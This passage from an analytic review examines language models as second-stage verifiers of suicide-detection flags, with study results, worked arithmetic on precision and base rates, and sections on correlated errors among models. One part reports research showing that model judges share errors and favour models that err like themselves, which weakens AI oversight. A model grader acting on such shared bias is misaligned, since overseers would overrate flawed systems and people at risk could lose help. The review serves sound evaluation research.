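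GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024, then re-read all 8,247 flagged entries to find the serious, current, first-person ones. Its prompt followed the staff's coding manual and included three labeled examples and up to 100 other entries that the same person had typed within an hour of the flagged one. Against the staff's labels, its precision was 0.34 and its recall (sensitivity) was 0.65.

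The paper gives no counts for this step, but the other figures allow a rough estimate. It is rough because the 14.5% is an average across participants, not a share of all entries.

| | Serious, current and first-person | Anything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Upheld by GPT-4o mini** | about 415 | about 805 | about 1,220 |
| **Rejected by GPT-4o mini** | about 225 | about 6,800 | about 7,025 |
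| **Total** | about 640 | about 7,605 | about 8,245 |

These figures give a specificity of about 89% and a kappa of about 0.38. Serious entries made up 8% of all flags and 34% of those the model upheld. But as a live second stage, the model would have cancelled a third of the flags an operator most needs to keep, and two-thirds of the flags it upheld would still have been wrong.

Bloom and colleagues also tried GPT-4o mini as the first system. Staff labeled all 171,468 entries from 22 participants, and 749 entries (0.44%) were related to suicide. The word list and the model each found 86% of these, but precision was 57% for the word list and 36% for the model, or roughly 490 wrong flags against 1,150. The comparison slightly favors the word list, because the researchers had refined it on 12,000 other entries from the first group, while the model had only a prompt with eight examples. They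 chose not to train a model on the entries because sharing it would have risked the participants' privacy.

### How poor labels can improve a comparison between groups

Although GPT-4o mini's labels were unreliable, they separated youths with a history of suicidal thoughts or behavior from those without one much better than the word list did. Bloom and colleagues compared how often flagged entries came from each group and expressed the difference as an odds ratio, which is 1 if the groups do not differ. For events this rare, the odds ratio is almost the same as the ratio of the two rates.

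| Entries counted | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| All word-list flags | 1.33 | 1.35 |
| Flags upheld by GPT-4o mini | 2.70 | 2.38 |
| Flags that staff judged suicide-related | 1.93 | Not labeled |
| Flags that staff judged serious, current and first-person | 3.27 | Not labeled |

Jokes explain much of this. Youths with and without a suicidal history joked about suicide about equally often (odds ratio 0.98), so counting jokes adds the same amount to both groups' rates and moves the ratio between them towards 1. Suppose that, in every 100,000 entries, youths with a history type 30 serious entries about suicide, youths without one type 10, and both groups type 60 jokes. The ratio is 90 to 70, or about 1.3, when the jokes are counted, and 30 to 10, or 3, when they are left out.

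Missed cases matter less when comparing two groups than they would in a live system. If the verifier finds 65% of the serious entries in each group, it keeps 19.5 of 30 in one and 6.5 of 10 in the other, and the ratio is still 3. The misses change the ratio only if the verifier misses a larger share in one group than in the other.

The wrongly upheld entries made up about two thirds of the total. If they had been equally common in both groups, the ratio would have been only about 1.4, so youths with a history probably wrote a disproportionate share of them. The staff's labels suggest which entries these were. Youths with a history also wrote more about the suicidal thoughts of the person they were messaging (2.92) and offered more support to others (3.06). Under the study's narrow definition, upholding a passive wish to be dead also counted as an error. GPT-4o mini may often have upheld text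 that was relevant to suicide but did not meet all the conditions in its prompt.

The verifier is therefore a reasonable addition to the word list for a researcher comparing two groups, but it is not reliable enough for an operator deciding whether to respond to one person's message. In research use, the flags it upheld were more closely related than the word-list flags to the severity of participants' suicidal thoughts at the start of the study, but the improvement was statistically clear only in the first group.

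### When people check a language model's flags

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) instead had a language model raise the flags and people check them. They collected 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had experienced psychological harm from using chatbots. All the logs showed signs of delusional thinking, which the chatbot had often encouraged.

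A preview version of Google's Gemini 3 Flash read each message together with the three before it. It scored the message from 0 to 10 against descriptions of 28 behaviors, 18 by the chatbot and 10 by the user. To count as suicidal thoughts, a message had to express the user's present or future wish or plan to die or seriously injure themselves. The description excluded past intentions and figures of speech, and a worked example excluded song lyrics. Only a score of 9 or 10 counted as a flag.

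Two of the researchers read every message the model had flagged for suicidal thoughts or for violent thoughts towards others, and settled their disagreements by discussion. They agreed with 69 of the 81 suicidal-thought flags (85%) and 82 of the 133 violent-thought flags (62%). They knew the model had flagged every message, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

These figures measure precision, and the study provides very little evidence about misses. Moore and colleagues chose the high cutoff to improve precision, which probably lowered sensitivity. They also had three people label 20 messages for each behavior without seeing the model's answers. The model had flagged ten of these messages, and the other ten were chosen at random. For suicidal thoughts, the model agreed with the majority on 18 of the 20, with a kappa of 0.80 and a sensitivity of 100%. But suicidal messages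 were so rare in these logs that ten random messages would almost certainly include none. The 100% comes from eight true cases, all of which the model had already flagged.

The violent-thought results show that 20 messages are too few to establish much. In the small sample, these results were identical to those for suicidal text, with eight of ten flags upheld and a kappa of 0.80, but the full review upheld only 62% of the violent-thought flags. If 62% of flags are correct, a random sample of ten will include at least eight correct ones about one time in five.

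### Sorting messages by type of crisis

Both studies so far treated people's labels as the correct answers. *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2026) also measured how much the experts agreed with each other. Four people with lived experience or a background in psychology or mental health practice labeled 206 messages from 12 public datasets as one of six types of crisis, including suicidal ideation and self-harm, or as "no crisis". Three language models each labeled the same messages three times.

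GPT-4o mini agreed with individual experts at an average kappa of 0.645, GPT-5 nano at 0.631 and Meta's Llama 4 Scout at 0.581. The experts agreed with each other at an average kappa of 0.553. The comparison is fair because each model was paired with one expert at a time, not with a majority vote.

Part of GPT-4o mini's lead came from one expert, with whom its kappa was 0.78, compared with only 0.54 with another. Excluding the expert it agreed with most lowers its average to 0.60, still higher than the 0.54 among the other three experts. On this task, the model was about as close to an expert as another expert would be. That does not make it more accurate than the experts, since a rater whose habits fall between theirs can agree fairly well with each of them.

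Agreement on suicidal ideation was probably higher than the overall kappa of 0.645, because raters rarely confused that label with another. Most of the disagreement concerned anxiety. When one expert chose "anxiety crisis", another chose "no crisis" about half the time, compared with 42% between GPT-4o mini and the experts. Risk-taking was the other label that raters often confused with "no crisis", and GPT-4o mini disagreed with the experts on it more often than the experts disagreed with each other.

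The test included few suicidal messages, however. GPT-4o mini later classified 18.6% of about 2,000 similar messages as suicidal ideation. If the 206 test messages had the same mix, about 38 concerned suicidal ideation. The test messages came from counseling transcripts, support forums and invented conversations about mental health, where people are likely to state their problem more openly than teenagers do in everyday messages.

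### From a yes-or-no answer to a level of risk

Some services want to know both whether a text mentions suicide and how serious it is. *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings* (Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) tested a language model on this task using 100 transcripts from krisenchat, a German crisis text service for people up to age 25. Four of the service's counselors, all trained in psychology, rated each transcript on 16 yes-or-no risk factors. A weighted total of these ratings placed the transcript in one of four risk levels. The researchers chose 25 transcripts from each level, all from female users aged 14 or over.

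The model was Mixtral-8x7B, in a compressed version that fits on one graphics card. For each question, a search step gave it up to five passages of about 500 tokens each instead of the whole transcript, which could contain thousands of messages. If Mixtral missed something, the search step may not have found the relevant passage.

Agreement varied greatly by risk factor. The counselors agreed perfectly on whether the user heard voices, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 1.00, and the model's agreement with them was between 0.91 and 0.97, depending on the prompt. The counselors agreed less on hopelessness, with an alpha of 0.62, and the model's agreement with them was between 0.24 and 0.42.

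Mixtral did poorly even in places where the human raters agreed. The counselors agreed closely on social withdrawal (alpha of 0.92), but Mixtral's balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was 62%, where guessing would give 50%. On suicidal ideation, its best balanced accuracy was 80%. When the prompt included no examples, it found only 4% of the suicide plans.

Mixtral also missed most of the transcripts at the highest level of risk. With examples in the prompt and the randomness of its answers set to zero, it found 31% of them. Without examples, it found 6%. Yet the paper reports seemingly good agreement with the counselors for these two versions, at 0.78 and 0.75.

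The discrepancy arises because the paper adjusts alpha to allow for disagreement within each group of raters. If a quarter of the transcripts were at the highest level, a model that found 6% of them and raised no false alarms would have an ordinary kappa below 0.1. The adjusted figures are therefore not comparable with the kappas in other studies. The version without examples put the same transcripts at the highest level in all 30 repetitions, so a model can be consistent about that level and still miss nearly all the transcripts that belong there.

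### Invented journals and real forum posts

*Evaluating Generative Pretrained Transformer (GPT) models for suicide risk assessment* (Holley, Daly and colleagues, 2025) reports much higher agreement. Five clinicians and five GPT models rated 125 invented journal entries as showing no, low, moderate or high risk. The models' ratings, combined into a consensus, exactly matched the clinicians' consensus on 65.6% of entries.

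Holley and colleagues then merged the four levels into two, counting moderate and high risk as a reason to intervene. Agreement rose to 92%, with a kappa of 0.84. The models' consensus identified 47 of the 50 entries on which the clinicians would intervene and wrongly included 7 of the other 75. Merging the levels removed most of the disagreement because it was between "no risk" and "low risk". The clinicians rated 55 entries "no risk" and 20 "low risk", while the models rated 31 "no risk" and 40 "low risk".

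The clinicians also rated their confidence from 1 to 10. On the 42 entries where their average confidence was lowest, their kappa with each other was 0.12, compared with 1.0 on the 21 where it was highest. The models' consensus matched the clinicians' consensus on whether to intervene for 83% of the low-confidence entries and 100% of the high-confidence ones. The 83% is difficult to interpret because the clinicians' consensus served as the correct answer, and on those entries they agreed only slightly more often than chance.

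The test entries were probably easier to rate than real journals would be. GPT-4o mini, one of the five models tested, wrote them. The researchers generated 500 entries, kept the 295 that two clinicians both found convincingly human, and selected 125 of those for variety. They had set half of the 500 to contain suicidal ideation at a chosen level of severity, so its signs may be clearer than in a real person's writing. Several of the researchers worked for NeuroFlow, whose digital health platform supplied the journal prompts. The researchers describe the study as a proof of concept and call for tests on real patients' text.

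*Evaluating LLM Reasoning for Suicide Screening with the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale* (Patil, Tao and Gedhu, 2025) tested five language models on about 1,200 real posts from r/SuicideWatch. The models rated the posts on seven levels, from 0 (unrelated to suicide) to 6 (an attempt or preparation for one). Every post was shorter than 128 words, and no user contributed more than one.

| Model | Exact match with human label | Weighted kappa |
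|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 73% | 0.88 |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 73% | 0.87 |
| Pixtral Large | 71% | 0.88 |
| LLaMA | 66% | 0.84 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 60% | 0.83 |

Gemini assigned the wrong level to four in ten posts but still had a weighted kappa of 0.83, because quadratic weights count small errors lightly. Patil and colleagues report that most mistakes were between neighboring levels, though their error figures show that a good number were larger. Claude was wrong on 27% of posts, so its average error across all posts would have been 0.27 levels if every mistake had been by one level. It was 0.45, and the average squared error was 1.04. Both figures would roughly fit if, for example, about 70% of the mistakes were by one level and the rest by about three.

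Neighboring levels can also call for different responses. The screening form that the models followed marks a person as high risk from level 4, where they have some intention of acting on their thoughts. Claude and o3-mini often confused level 4 with level 3, where someone has thought about a method but expressed no intention. Weighted kappa gives that mistake the same weight as confusing levels 1 and 2.

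The boundary between level 0 and the higher levels matters most for a verifier. Pixtral Large and Gemini tended to assign level 1 or 2 to posts that people had judged unrelated to suicide. Level 1 covers a wish to go to sleep and not wake up, so a model that applied the form literally could uphold the flag on the student's message about exams.

### One model, very different scores

For each of the six studies, the table gives the measure closest to judging whether a flag or label is right.

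| Study and text | Model | Human raters | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom and colleagues: flagged phone entries | GPT-4o mini | Trained staff | Precision; sensitivity | 34%; 65% |
| Moore and colleagues: chatbot logs | Gemini 3 Flash preview | Two researchers | Precision for suicidal thoughts | 85% |
| Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues: mental health messages | GPT-4o mini | Four experts | Kappa with experts; kappa among experts | 0.645; 0.553 |
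| Thomas and colleagues: crisis-line transcripts | Mixtral-8x7B | Four counselors | Sensitivity for very high risk, by prompt | 6% to 31% |
| Holley and colleagues: invented journals | Consensus of five GPT models | Five clinicians | Kappa on whether to intervene | 0.84 |
| Patil and colleagues: r/SuicideWatch posts | Claude 3 Sonnet | Psychologists and trained assessors | Exact match on seven levels | 73% |

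Three of these studies used GPT-4o mini, so differences between models cannot explain why it did so much better in some than in others. On the invented journals, it had a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 91%, the same as the consensus of all five models. On the mental health messages, it agreed with experts better than the experts agreed with each other. On the phone entries, two of every three flags it upheld were wrong.

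Much of that contrast comes from the difference in base rates. The clinicians would have intervened on 40% of the journal entries, but only about 8% of the flagged phone entries were serious, current and first-person. GPT-4o mini's specificity was about 90% on both. If 40% of the phone flags had been true cases, its precision on them would have been about 80%, not far below the 87% it achieved on the journals.

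The model's sensitivity fell from 94% to 65%, and the base rate does not explain the drop. The phone entries were real, short and full of slang, and the prompt set several conditions at once. An operator choosing a verifier for a general chatbot should therefore give more weight to the phone study than to the journals, even though the journal result of 0.84 looks better.

### Grading a chatbot's reply

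Studies of chatbot safety often also use a language model to judge whether the chatbot's reply was appropriate. Papers call the model a judge in both cases, so readers can easily mistake its agreement with humans on replies for its agreement with them on users' messages. Only agreement on users' messages is relevant to checking suicide flags.

Language models and human raters can differ even within a single study. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues had two experts grade replies on a scale from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate). The three models that had sorted the messages graded the same replies.

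| Compared with the experts | Within one point | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
| The other expert | 95% | 0.46 points |
| GPT-4o mini | 84% | 0.65 points |
| GPT-5 nano | 79% | 0.68 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 78% | 0.73 points |
| Average of the three models | 77% | 0.67 points |

On the replies, the experts agreed with each other clearly better than GPT-4o mini agreed with them, the reverse of the result for the users' messages. Averaging the three models' scores, which the researchers call a jury, did not beat GPT-4o mini alone. They suggest that averaging pulls scores towards the middle of the scale and cannot remove a bias that the models share. Llama 4 Scout, for example, scored replies higher than the experts did in 35% of comparisons and lower in only 7%.

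Scoring within one point of an expert is also easy on a five-point scale. A judge that gave every reply a 4 would be within one point whenever the expert gave a 3, 4 or 5, but it would never identify a harmful reply.

The researchers then used GPT-4o mini to grade 30,660 replies from five models, including itself. It gave its own replies the lowest average score, 4.55, compared with 4.94 for GPT-5 nano, so there is no obvious sign that it favored its own replies.

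The chatbot's replies were also harder to judge than users' messages in the delusion study. In the samples of 20 messages, Gemini's kappa with the human majority was 0.80 for users' suicidal thoughts but 0.30 for chatbot messages that encourage or enable self-harm. The human majority agreed with only three of Gemini's ten flags for such chatbot messages. Moore and colleagues report that the chatbot encouraged or facilitated self-harm after 9.9% of users' suicidal messages. They checked all the flagged user messages by hand, but not all the labels on the replies, so this percentage is much less certain than the count of 69 suicidal messages.

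### Newer models and untested groups

All the models in these six studies came out before 2026, though three of the papers appeared that year. The phone study's precision of 34% comes from one small 2024 model with one prompt, and a larger or newer model might do much better. On the invented journals, GPT-3.5 Turbo had a specificity of 47%, while the four later models reached 87% to 92%. But a newer model is not always a better rater. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues found that GPT-5 nano gave safer replies to people in crisis than GPT-4o mini, which is a year older, but agreed slightly less with the experts about which messages showed a crisis. GPT-5 nano is also the smallest model in its family, so its results are weak evidence of how well the larger ones would do.

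Training a model for the task might also help. Bloom and colleagues call this an important next step, because their word list had been adjusted to teenagers' language and GPT-4o mini had not.

None of the six studies tested the exact arrangement many operators use, in which a language model re-reads a neural classifier's flags on ordinary conversations and people judge the same texts. Bloom and colleagues used everyday text with human labels, but flagged it with a word list. Song and colleagues did use a neural classifier, but labeled each post by the forum it appeared in. A neural classifier may make different mistakes from a word list, so a language model that is good at rejecting one system's wrong flags may be worse at rejecting the other's.

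There is also little evidence for some of the people these systems are meant to protect. The crisis-line study excluded boys, men and nonbinary users. Bloom and colleagues had a third group of 30 children and adolescents aged 8 to 16, but only 34 of their 54,221 entries were related to suicide. The word list had an F1 of 0.40 in this group, compared with 0.68 among the older participants. The researchers did not run GPT-4o mini on this group because the staff allowed to see the children's text did not have access to the privacy-protected version of the model.

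## What if the classifier and the verifier make the same mistakes?

In the phone study, GPT-4o mini checked flags raised by a word list and upheld only about a tenth of the wrong ones. A word list works very differently from a language model, but a neural classifier has more in common with its verifier. If both tend to misread the same texts, the verifier will uphold many more of the classifier's mistakes.

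For example, two verifiers might re-read the same 1,000 flags, of which 600 are correct. Both uphold 95% of the correct flags. The first upholds 10% of the wrong ones, and the second, which shares the classifier's weaknesses, upholds 60%.

| | Different weaknesses | Shared weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags upheld | 570 of 600 | 570 of 600 |
| Wrong flags upheld | 40 of 400 | 240 of 400 |
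| **Flags confirmed** | **610 (61%)** | **810 (81%)** |
| Confirmed flags that are right | 93% | 70% |

An operator without a reference standard sees only how many flags the verifier confirmed. The classifier's precision is 60% in both columns, but the less independent check makes it look like 81%.

The property that the second verifier lacks is conditional independence. *Evaluation of three 3ABC ELISAs for foot-and-mouth disease non-structural antibodies* explains it for blood tests in cattle: once we know an animal's true status, the result of one test tells us nothing more about the result of the other. For suicide flags, let *T* be the true label of a text, *C* the classifier's label and *V* the verifier's, each 1 for suicidal and 0 for not. The two systems are conditionally independent if, for both values of *t*,

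P(*V* = 1 | *C* = 1, *T* = *t*) = P(*V* = 1 | *T* = *t*)

Two accurate systems will agree on most texts because both are usually right. If their errors are conditionally independent, meaning independent given a text's true label, a verifier that wrongly accepts 10% of all non-suicidal texts as suicidal will also accept 10% of the non-suicidal texts that the classifier flagged.

### How a weak correlation can spoil a check

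Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two systems accept the same false claim. If they wrongly accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the false claims, and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the share that both accept is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Suppose the 400 wrong flags came from 40,000 non-suicidal texts, so *p*₁ is 1%, and each verifier would wrongly accept 10% of all 40,000. With no correlation, the classifier and the verifier would both be wrong on 0.1% of the texts, or 40. An overlap of 240 requires a correlation of only 0.17, but the highest possible correlation here is about 0.30, even if the verifier upheld every false alarm. The maximum is this low because the classifier's false alarms are so rare.

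Shared misses distort a check in a similar way. Suppose there are 1,000 true cases, and the classifier and the verifier each find 800. In an independent relabelling, the operator scores the classifier against the verifier's 800. If their misses are independent, the classifier has found 640 of these, and its estimated sensitivity is 80%, which is correct. If they mostly miss the same cases, the classifier might have found 760 of the 800, for an estimate of 95%. (This ignores the verifier's false positives.)

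In a live second stage, however, the same overlap is useful because the verifier would uphold 760 of the classifier's 800 correct flags instead of 640. Fewer people would then lose a helpline banner. An operator therefore wants a verifier that rejects the classifier's false flags and upholds its correct ones.

### Where shared mistakes come from

Some texts are hard for any reader, so the classifier and the verifier may both get them wrong. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* (Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues, 2023) notes that severe infections are easier to detect, so different tests tend to find the same patients and miss the same ones. In people without the disease, another parasite may cause false positives on several tests at once. Similarly, most systems will recognize an explicit statement of suicidal intent, many will miss a vague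 one, and several may wrongly flag a dark joke.

The two systems can also share mistakes because of how operators build them. Language models learn from overlapping web text, so two of them may have learned the same association between not waking up and suicide. The classifier's labelers and the verifier may also use the same written definition. If that definition counts "I can't cope anymore" as suicidal, both systems may flag the student who wanted to sleep until exams were over, and the verifier's agreement will show only that it applied the same rule.

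Missing context is harder to fix by changing models. If both systems read the exam message without the student's earlier messages, both may label it harmless, even if they come from different companies and use different definitions.

### When the verifier has labeled the training data

Expert labels are scarce, so some researchers train classifiers on posts labeled by a language model. Nguyen and Pham (2024), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Suicide Detection on Social Media*, did this for a competition that supplied 500 Reddit posts with expert labels and 1,500 without. They had three models label the 1,500: Qwen2-72B-Instruct, which they prompted, and two smaller models they had trained on the expert labels. They kept the 902 posts on which all three agreed and trained new classifiers on these and the 500 expert-labeled posts.

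Nguyen and Pham tested this filter on the 500 expert-labeled posts. Individually, the three models labeled 70% to 77% of the posts correctly. All three agreed on 64.6% of the posts, and those shared labels were more accurate, at 88.5%. But all three still gave the same wrong label to about 37 posts. If their errors had been independent, they would all have been wrong on only about 9, and not always with the same label. Some of the excess may come from posts whose expert label is debatable.

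If the same error rate held for the 902 posts, about 100 of them had wrong labels. The filter had removed the mistakes the models disagreed on and kept the ones they shared. Suppose an operator uses Qwen2 to verify a classifier trained on these posts. Qwen2 with the original prompt would confirm every label on the 902 posts, because the researchers kept only posts where it had already given that label. Qwen2 and the classifier would agree less on new posts, but their agreement would still partly measure how well the classifier had learned to imitate Qwen2. If the classifier imitated it perfectly, Qwen2 would confirm all its flags, including the wrong ones.

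Nguyen and Pham avoided this problem in their evaluation by validating only on expert labels. But their final system combines Qwen2, which gets two votes, with four models trained partly on Qwen2's labels. Agreement among these models is therefore weak evidence that a label is right.

The evaluation is less clear in a later paper, *Hierarchical Dual-Head Model for Suicide Risk Assessment via MentalRoBERTa* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2025), which describes a classifier trained to predict the risk level of a person's next post from the previous five. The researchers enlarged the dataset with 3,722 sequences of posts from r/SuicideWatch. Several language models labeled each sequence under the same guidelines, and the researchers treated the majority label as the ground truth.

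The average F1 across the four risk levels rose from 0.35 to 0.51 with the enlarged dataset, which also included paraphrases written by a language model. But Yang and colleagues measured the higher score by cross-validation on the enlarged dataset, so the test posts apparently included some that language models had labeled. The classifier may therefore have improved partly because it got better at predicting what a language model would answer. A verifier from the same group of models could well confirm the improvement. An operator who buys such a classifier may not know which models labeled its training data.

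### How often do models repeat each other's errors?

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports the closest test of a classifier paired with a language model. It compares two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three language models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Decision models return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. Each of the five systems made 5,003 judgments on material such as essays, chemistry answers and chatbot replies, using the same written criteria.

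When the language models checked Jev's most confident errors, 96.0% of their verdicts gave the same wrong answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. More expensive models from the same three companies also repeated the errors.

Rao and Callison-Burch also simulated a two-stage system in which a decision model passed its uncertain cases to a language model. Even with the best possible thresholds, chosen using the correct answers, the combination beat the best single system by at most 2.7 percentage points, and its main benefit was lower cost.

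Some of these shared errors may not be misreadings. On most of the graded scales, Jev and the language models gave lower scores than the human raters, and Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the raters may have followed unwritten conventions. The Decider is a retrained language model, so its results may not apply to a simpler classifier. Still, if clinicians have unwritten rules about suicidal text, a classifier and a verifier that both follow the written rules will disagree with the clinicians on the same texts.

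Larger studies of multiple-choice questions found the same pattern. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a second set of questions, with 349 models and usually ten options, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

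Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar trend in 130 models. They compared only models from different developers and measured how much their mistakes overlapped after allowing for each model's accuracy. The overlap was greater among more capable models. A stronger verifier will usually make fewer errors, but it may share a larger proportion of them with another strong model.

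Both groups also tested how shared errors affect one model's grading of another. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others. The grader overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. A large verifier could overestimate the accuracy of a small classifier in the same way. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the written answers of 39 others, and all nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B rated Qwen2.5-7B above Llama-3.1-70B, though the Llama model had answered 51% of the multiple-choice questions correctly and Qwen2.5-7B only 41%.

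### Does a verifier from another company help?

The easiest remedy is to choose a verifier from a different model family, but this assumes that separately developed models fail on different texts. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) supports that assumption. The researchers tested 37 models on nine sets of problems, including mathematics, logic and factual questions, and found that models checked answers from other families more usefully than answers from their own. Stronger models were more likely to accept a wrong answer if it came from themselves or another model in their family.

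However, those verifiers were reading solutions that another model had written, and a model may be more likely to accept reasoning like its own. A suicide verifier reads a person's message, so models that all judge the same fixed texts are a better comparison. Gorbett and colleagues ran such a test with 15 models, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

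I expect a somewhat larger benefit for suicide flags. The systems in that study made many errors, so they would often have accepted the same false claims by chance. In our example, chance accounts for only 40 of the 240 wrongly upheld flags, and the correlation accounts for the other 200. If changing model families reduced the correlation by the same proportion (28%), the verifier would uphold about 184 wrong flags, and 76% of the confirmed flags would be right instead of 70%. This would be a useful improvement, but still well below the 93% from an independent check.

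### Does a panel of models help?

A panel takes a majority vote among several models. The argument for using one goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. A majority becomes more reliable as voters are added if each voter is right more than half the time and their errors are independent. Either condition can fail when the voters are models checking a suicide-detection classifier's flags.

The verifier with shared weaknesses upholds 60% of the wrong flags. If three such verifiers voted and their errors were independent, the majority would uphold 65% of those flags. With nine, it would uphold 73%. Voting makes the result worse when each verifier is usually wrong about a certain kind of text, and wrong flags are texts that one system has already misclassified.

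Independence between the judges is also rare. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and scored them against the majority of 100 people. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.39. For *k* judges with an average correlation of *ρ*, the number of independent votes that would carry the same information is

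*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

which gives about 2.2 for Kohli's nine judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 votes.

A panel of nine language models was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and its best member alone was right on 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. The three most similar pairs of models all came from different companies. Kohli estimates that ten people would have been worth four to six independent votes, which is a good reason to include a human in the panel.

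Panels can still be useful. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 combinations of model and prompt labeled shopping data. Together they were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, but they did better than any one combination alone. On mental health conversations, however, the three-model jury of Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues did not beat GPT-4o mini.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, points out that a vote must be wrong whenever every member is wrong, whatever the voting rule. All 67 models that Chen tested failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), while a calculation from the correlations between pairs of models had predicted 2.3%. So even if the correlations between pairs were low, all the models in a panel could still miss the same cases. If every available model misses a certain kind of indirect disclosure, adding more of them to the panel will not help.

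### Can statistics replace the reference standard?

Medical and veterinary researchers often have several imperfect tests and no way to learn who is truly infected. They use latent class models, which treat the true status as an unknown and estimate each test's accuracy from the pattern of agreement. Hui and Walter published a widely used version in 1980. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists its requirements for two tests:

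- The researchers apply both tests in at least two populations with different base rates.
- Each test has the same sensitivity and specificity in every population.
- The tests are conditionally independent.

If *b* is the base rate in one population, Se is sensitivity and Sp is specificity, the chance that both tests are positive is

Se₁Se₂*b* + (1 − Sp₁)(1 − Sp₂)(1 − *b*)

The other three combinations of results have similar expressions. Each population gives three independent proportions, since the four must add up to 1. Two populations therefore give six, which is enough to solve for the six unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and two base rates.

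An operator could try this with a classifier and a verifier on two services, but the verifier would have to read unflagged texts as well as flagged ones. The second requirement is also doubtful, because GPT-4o mini's sensitivity was 94% on invented journals but 65% on phone entries.

The third requirement is the most serious problem. Suppose both systems have a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 90%, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5 among suicidal texts and also among non-suicidal ones. Even with unlimited data, Hui and Walter's method would estimate a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 96% for both systems. These estimates would fit all six proportions perfectly, so no one could detect the mistake from the data.

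With more than two tests, researchers can check how well the model fits, but the checks are unreliable. In *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024) simulated 504,000 datasets with four tests, two of which had correlated results in infected people. A model that assumed independence typically overestimated the sensitivity of those two tests by about 9 percentage points, and sometimes by 40. The usual diagnostic plot identified the correlated pair 12% of the time and wrongly pointed to the other two tests 65% of the time.

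Researchers can also build the correlation between errors into the model. Keddie and colleagues recommend doing so even when researchers are unsure that a correlation exists, because it loses little precision. However, their simulations combined four similar blood tests with a laboratory culture, which helped because it works differently and its errors were independent of the blood tests' errors. Three language models and a neural classifier would be like the four blood tests alone, without an independent test.

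Gorbett and colleagues show that an operator can detect some shared errors without labels and without assuming that the models err independently. The operator asks two language models whether a writer expresses suicidal thoughts, and separately whether the writer does not. If both models answer yes to both questions, they must have made a shared mistake. But if both give the same wrong answer consistently across the two questions, their replies look the same as if they were both right, and the operator needs outside evidence to tell the difference.

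Human labels can supply that evidence if the raters' mistakes are independent of the models'. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) warns that if the people who build a reference set share the models' biases, estimates based on it will be wrong with no sign of the error. Showing raters the verifier's answer before they give their own could easily introduce such a bias.

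## Which errors do language models make on suicidal text, and do they know when they are wrong?

A verifier can uphold a wrong flag, for example by taking a joke literally, or reject a correct one, for example by missing a disclosure made through metaphor. Knowing which mistakes to expect lets an operator judge whether the check is more likely to overstate the classifier's precision or to cancel banners that people need. A better prompt reduces several of these mistakes, but the model's confidence is much less help in identifying them.

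### Jokes, slang and pictures

In the phone study, about a fifth of the suicide-related entries that the word list flagged were jokes or exaggeration. Memes are a harder test because most are meant as jokes. *FigSIM* (Chen, Carrotte and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,049 memes from the Reddit forum r/SuicideMeme. Two annotators, one from psychology and one from computing, rated the severity of each meme on levels adapted from the Columbia scale, and a third settled their disagreements. All but 146 of the memes contained irony, a metaphor or a pun.

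The researchers first ran three moderation classifiers of the kind that platforms use. For each level, the table gives the share of memes that the systems flagged for suicide or self-harm.

| Annotators' severity level | Azure AI Content Safety | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI moderation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 30% | 14% |
| Wish to be dead | 27% | 31% | 24% |
| Suicidal ideation | 62% | 39% | 48% |
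| Planning | 56% | 51% | 50% |
| Attempt | 66% | 43% | 58% |

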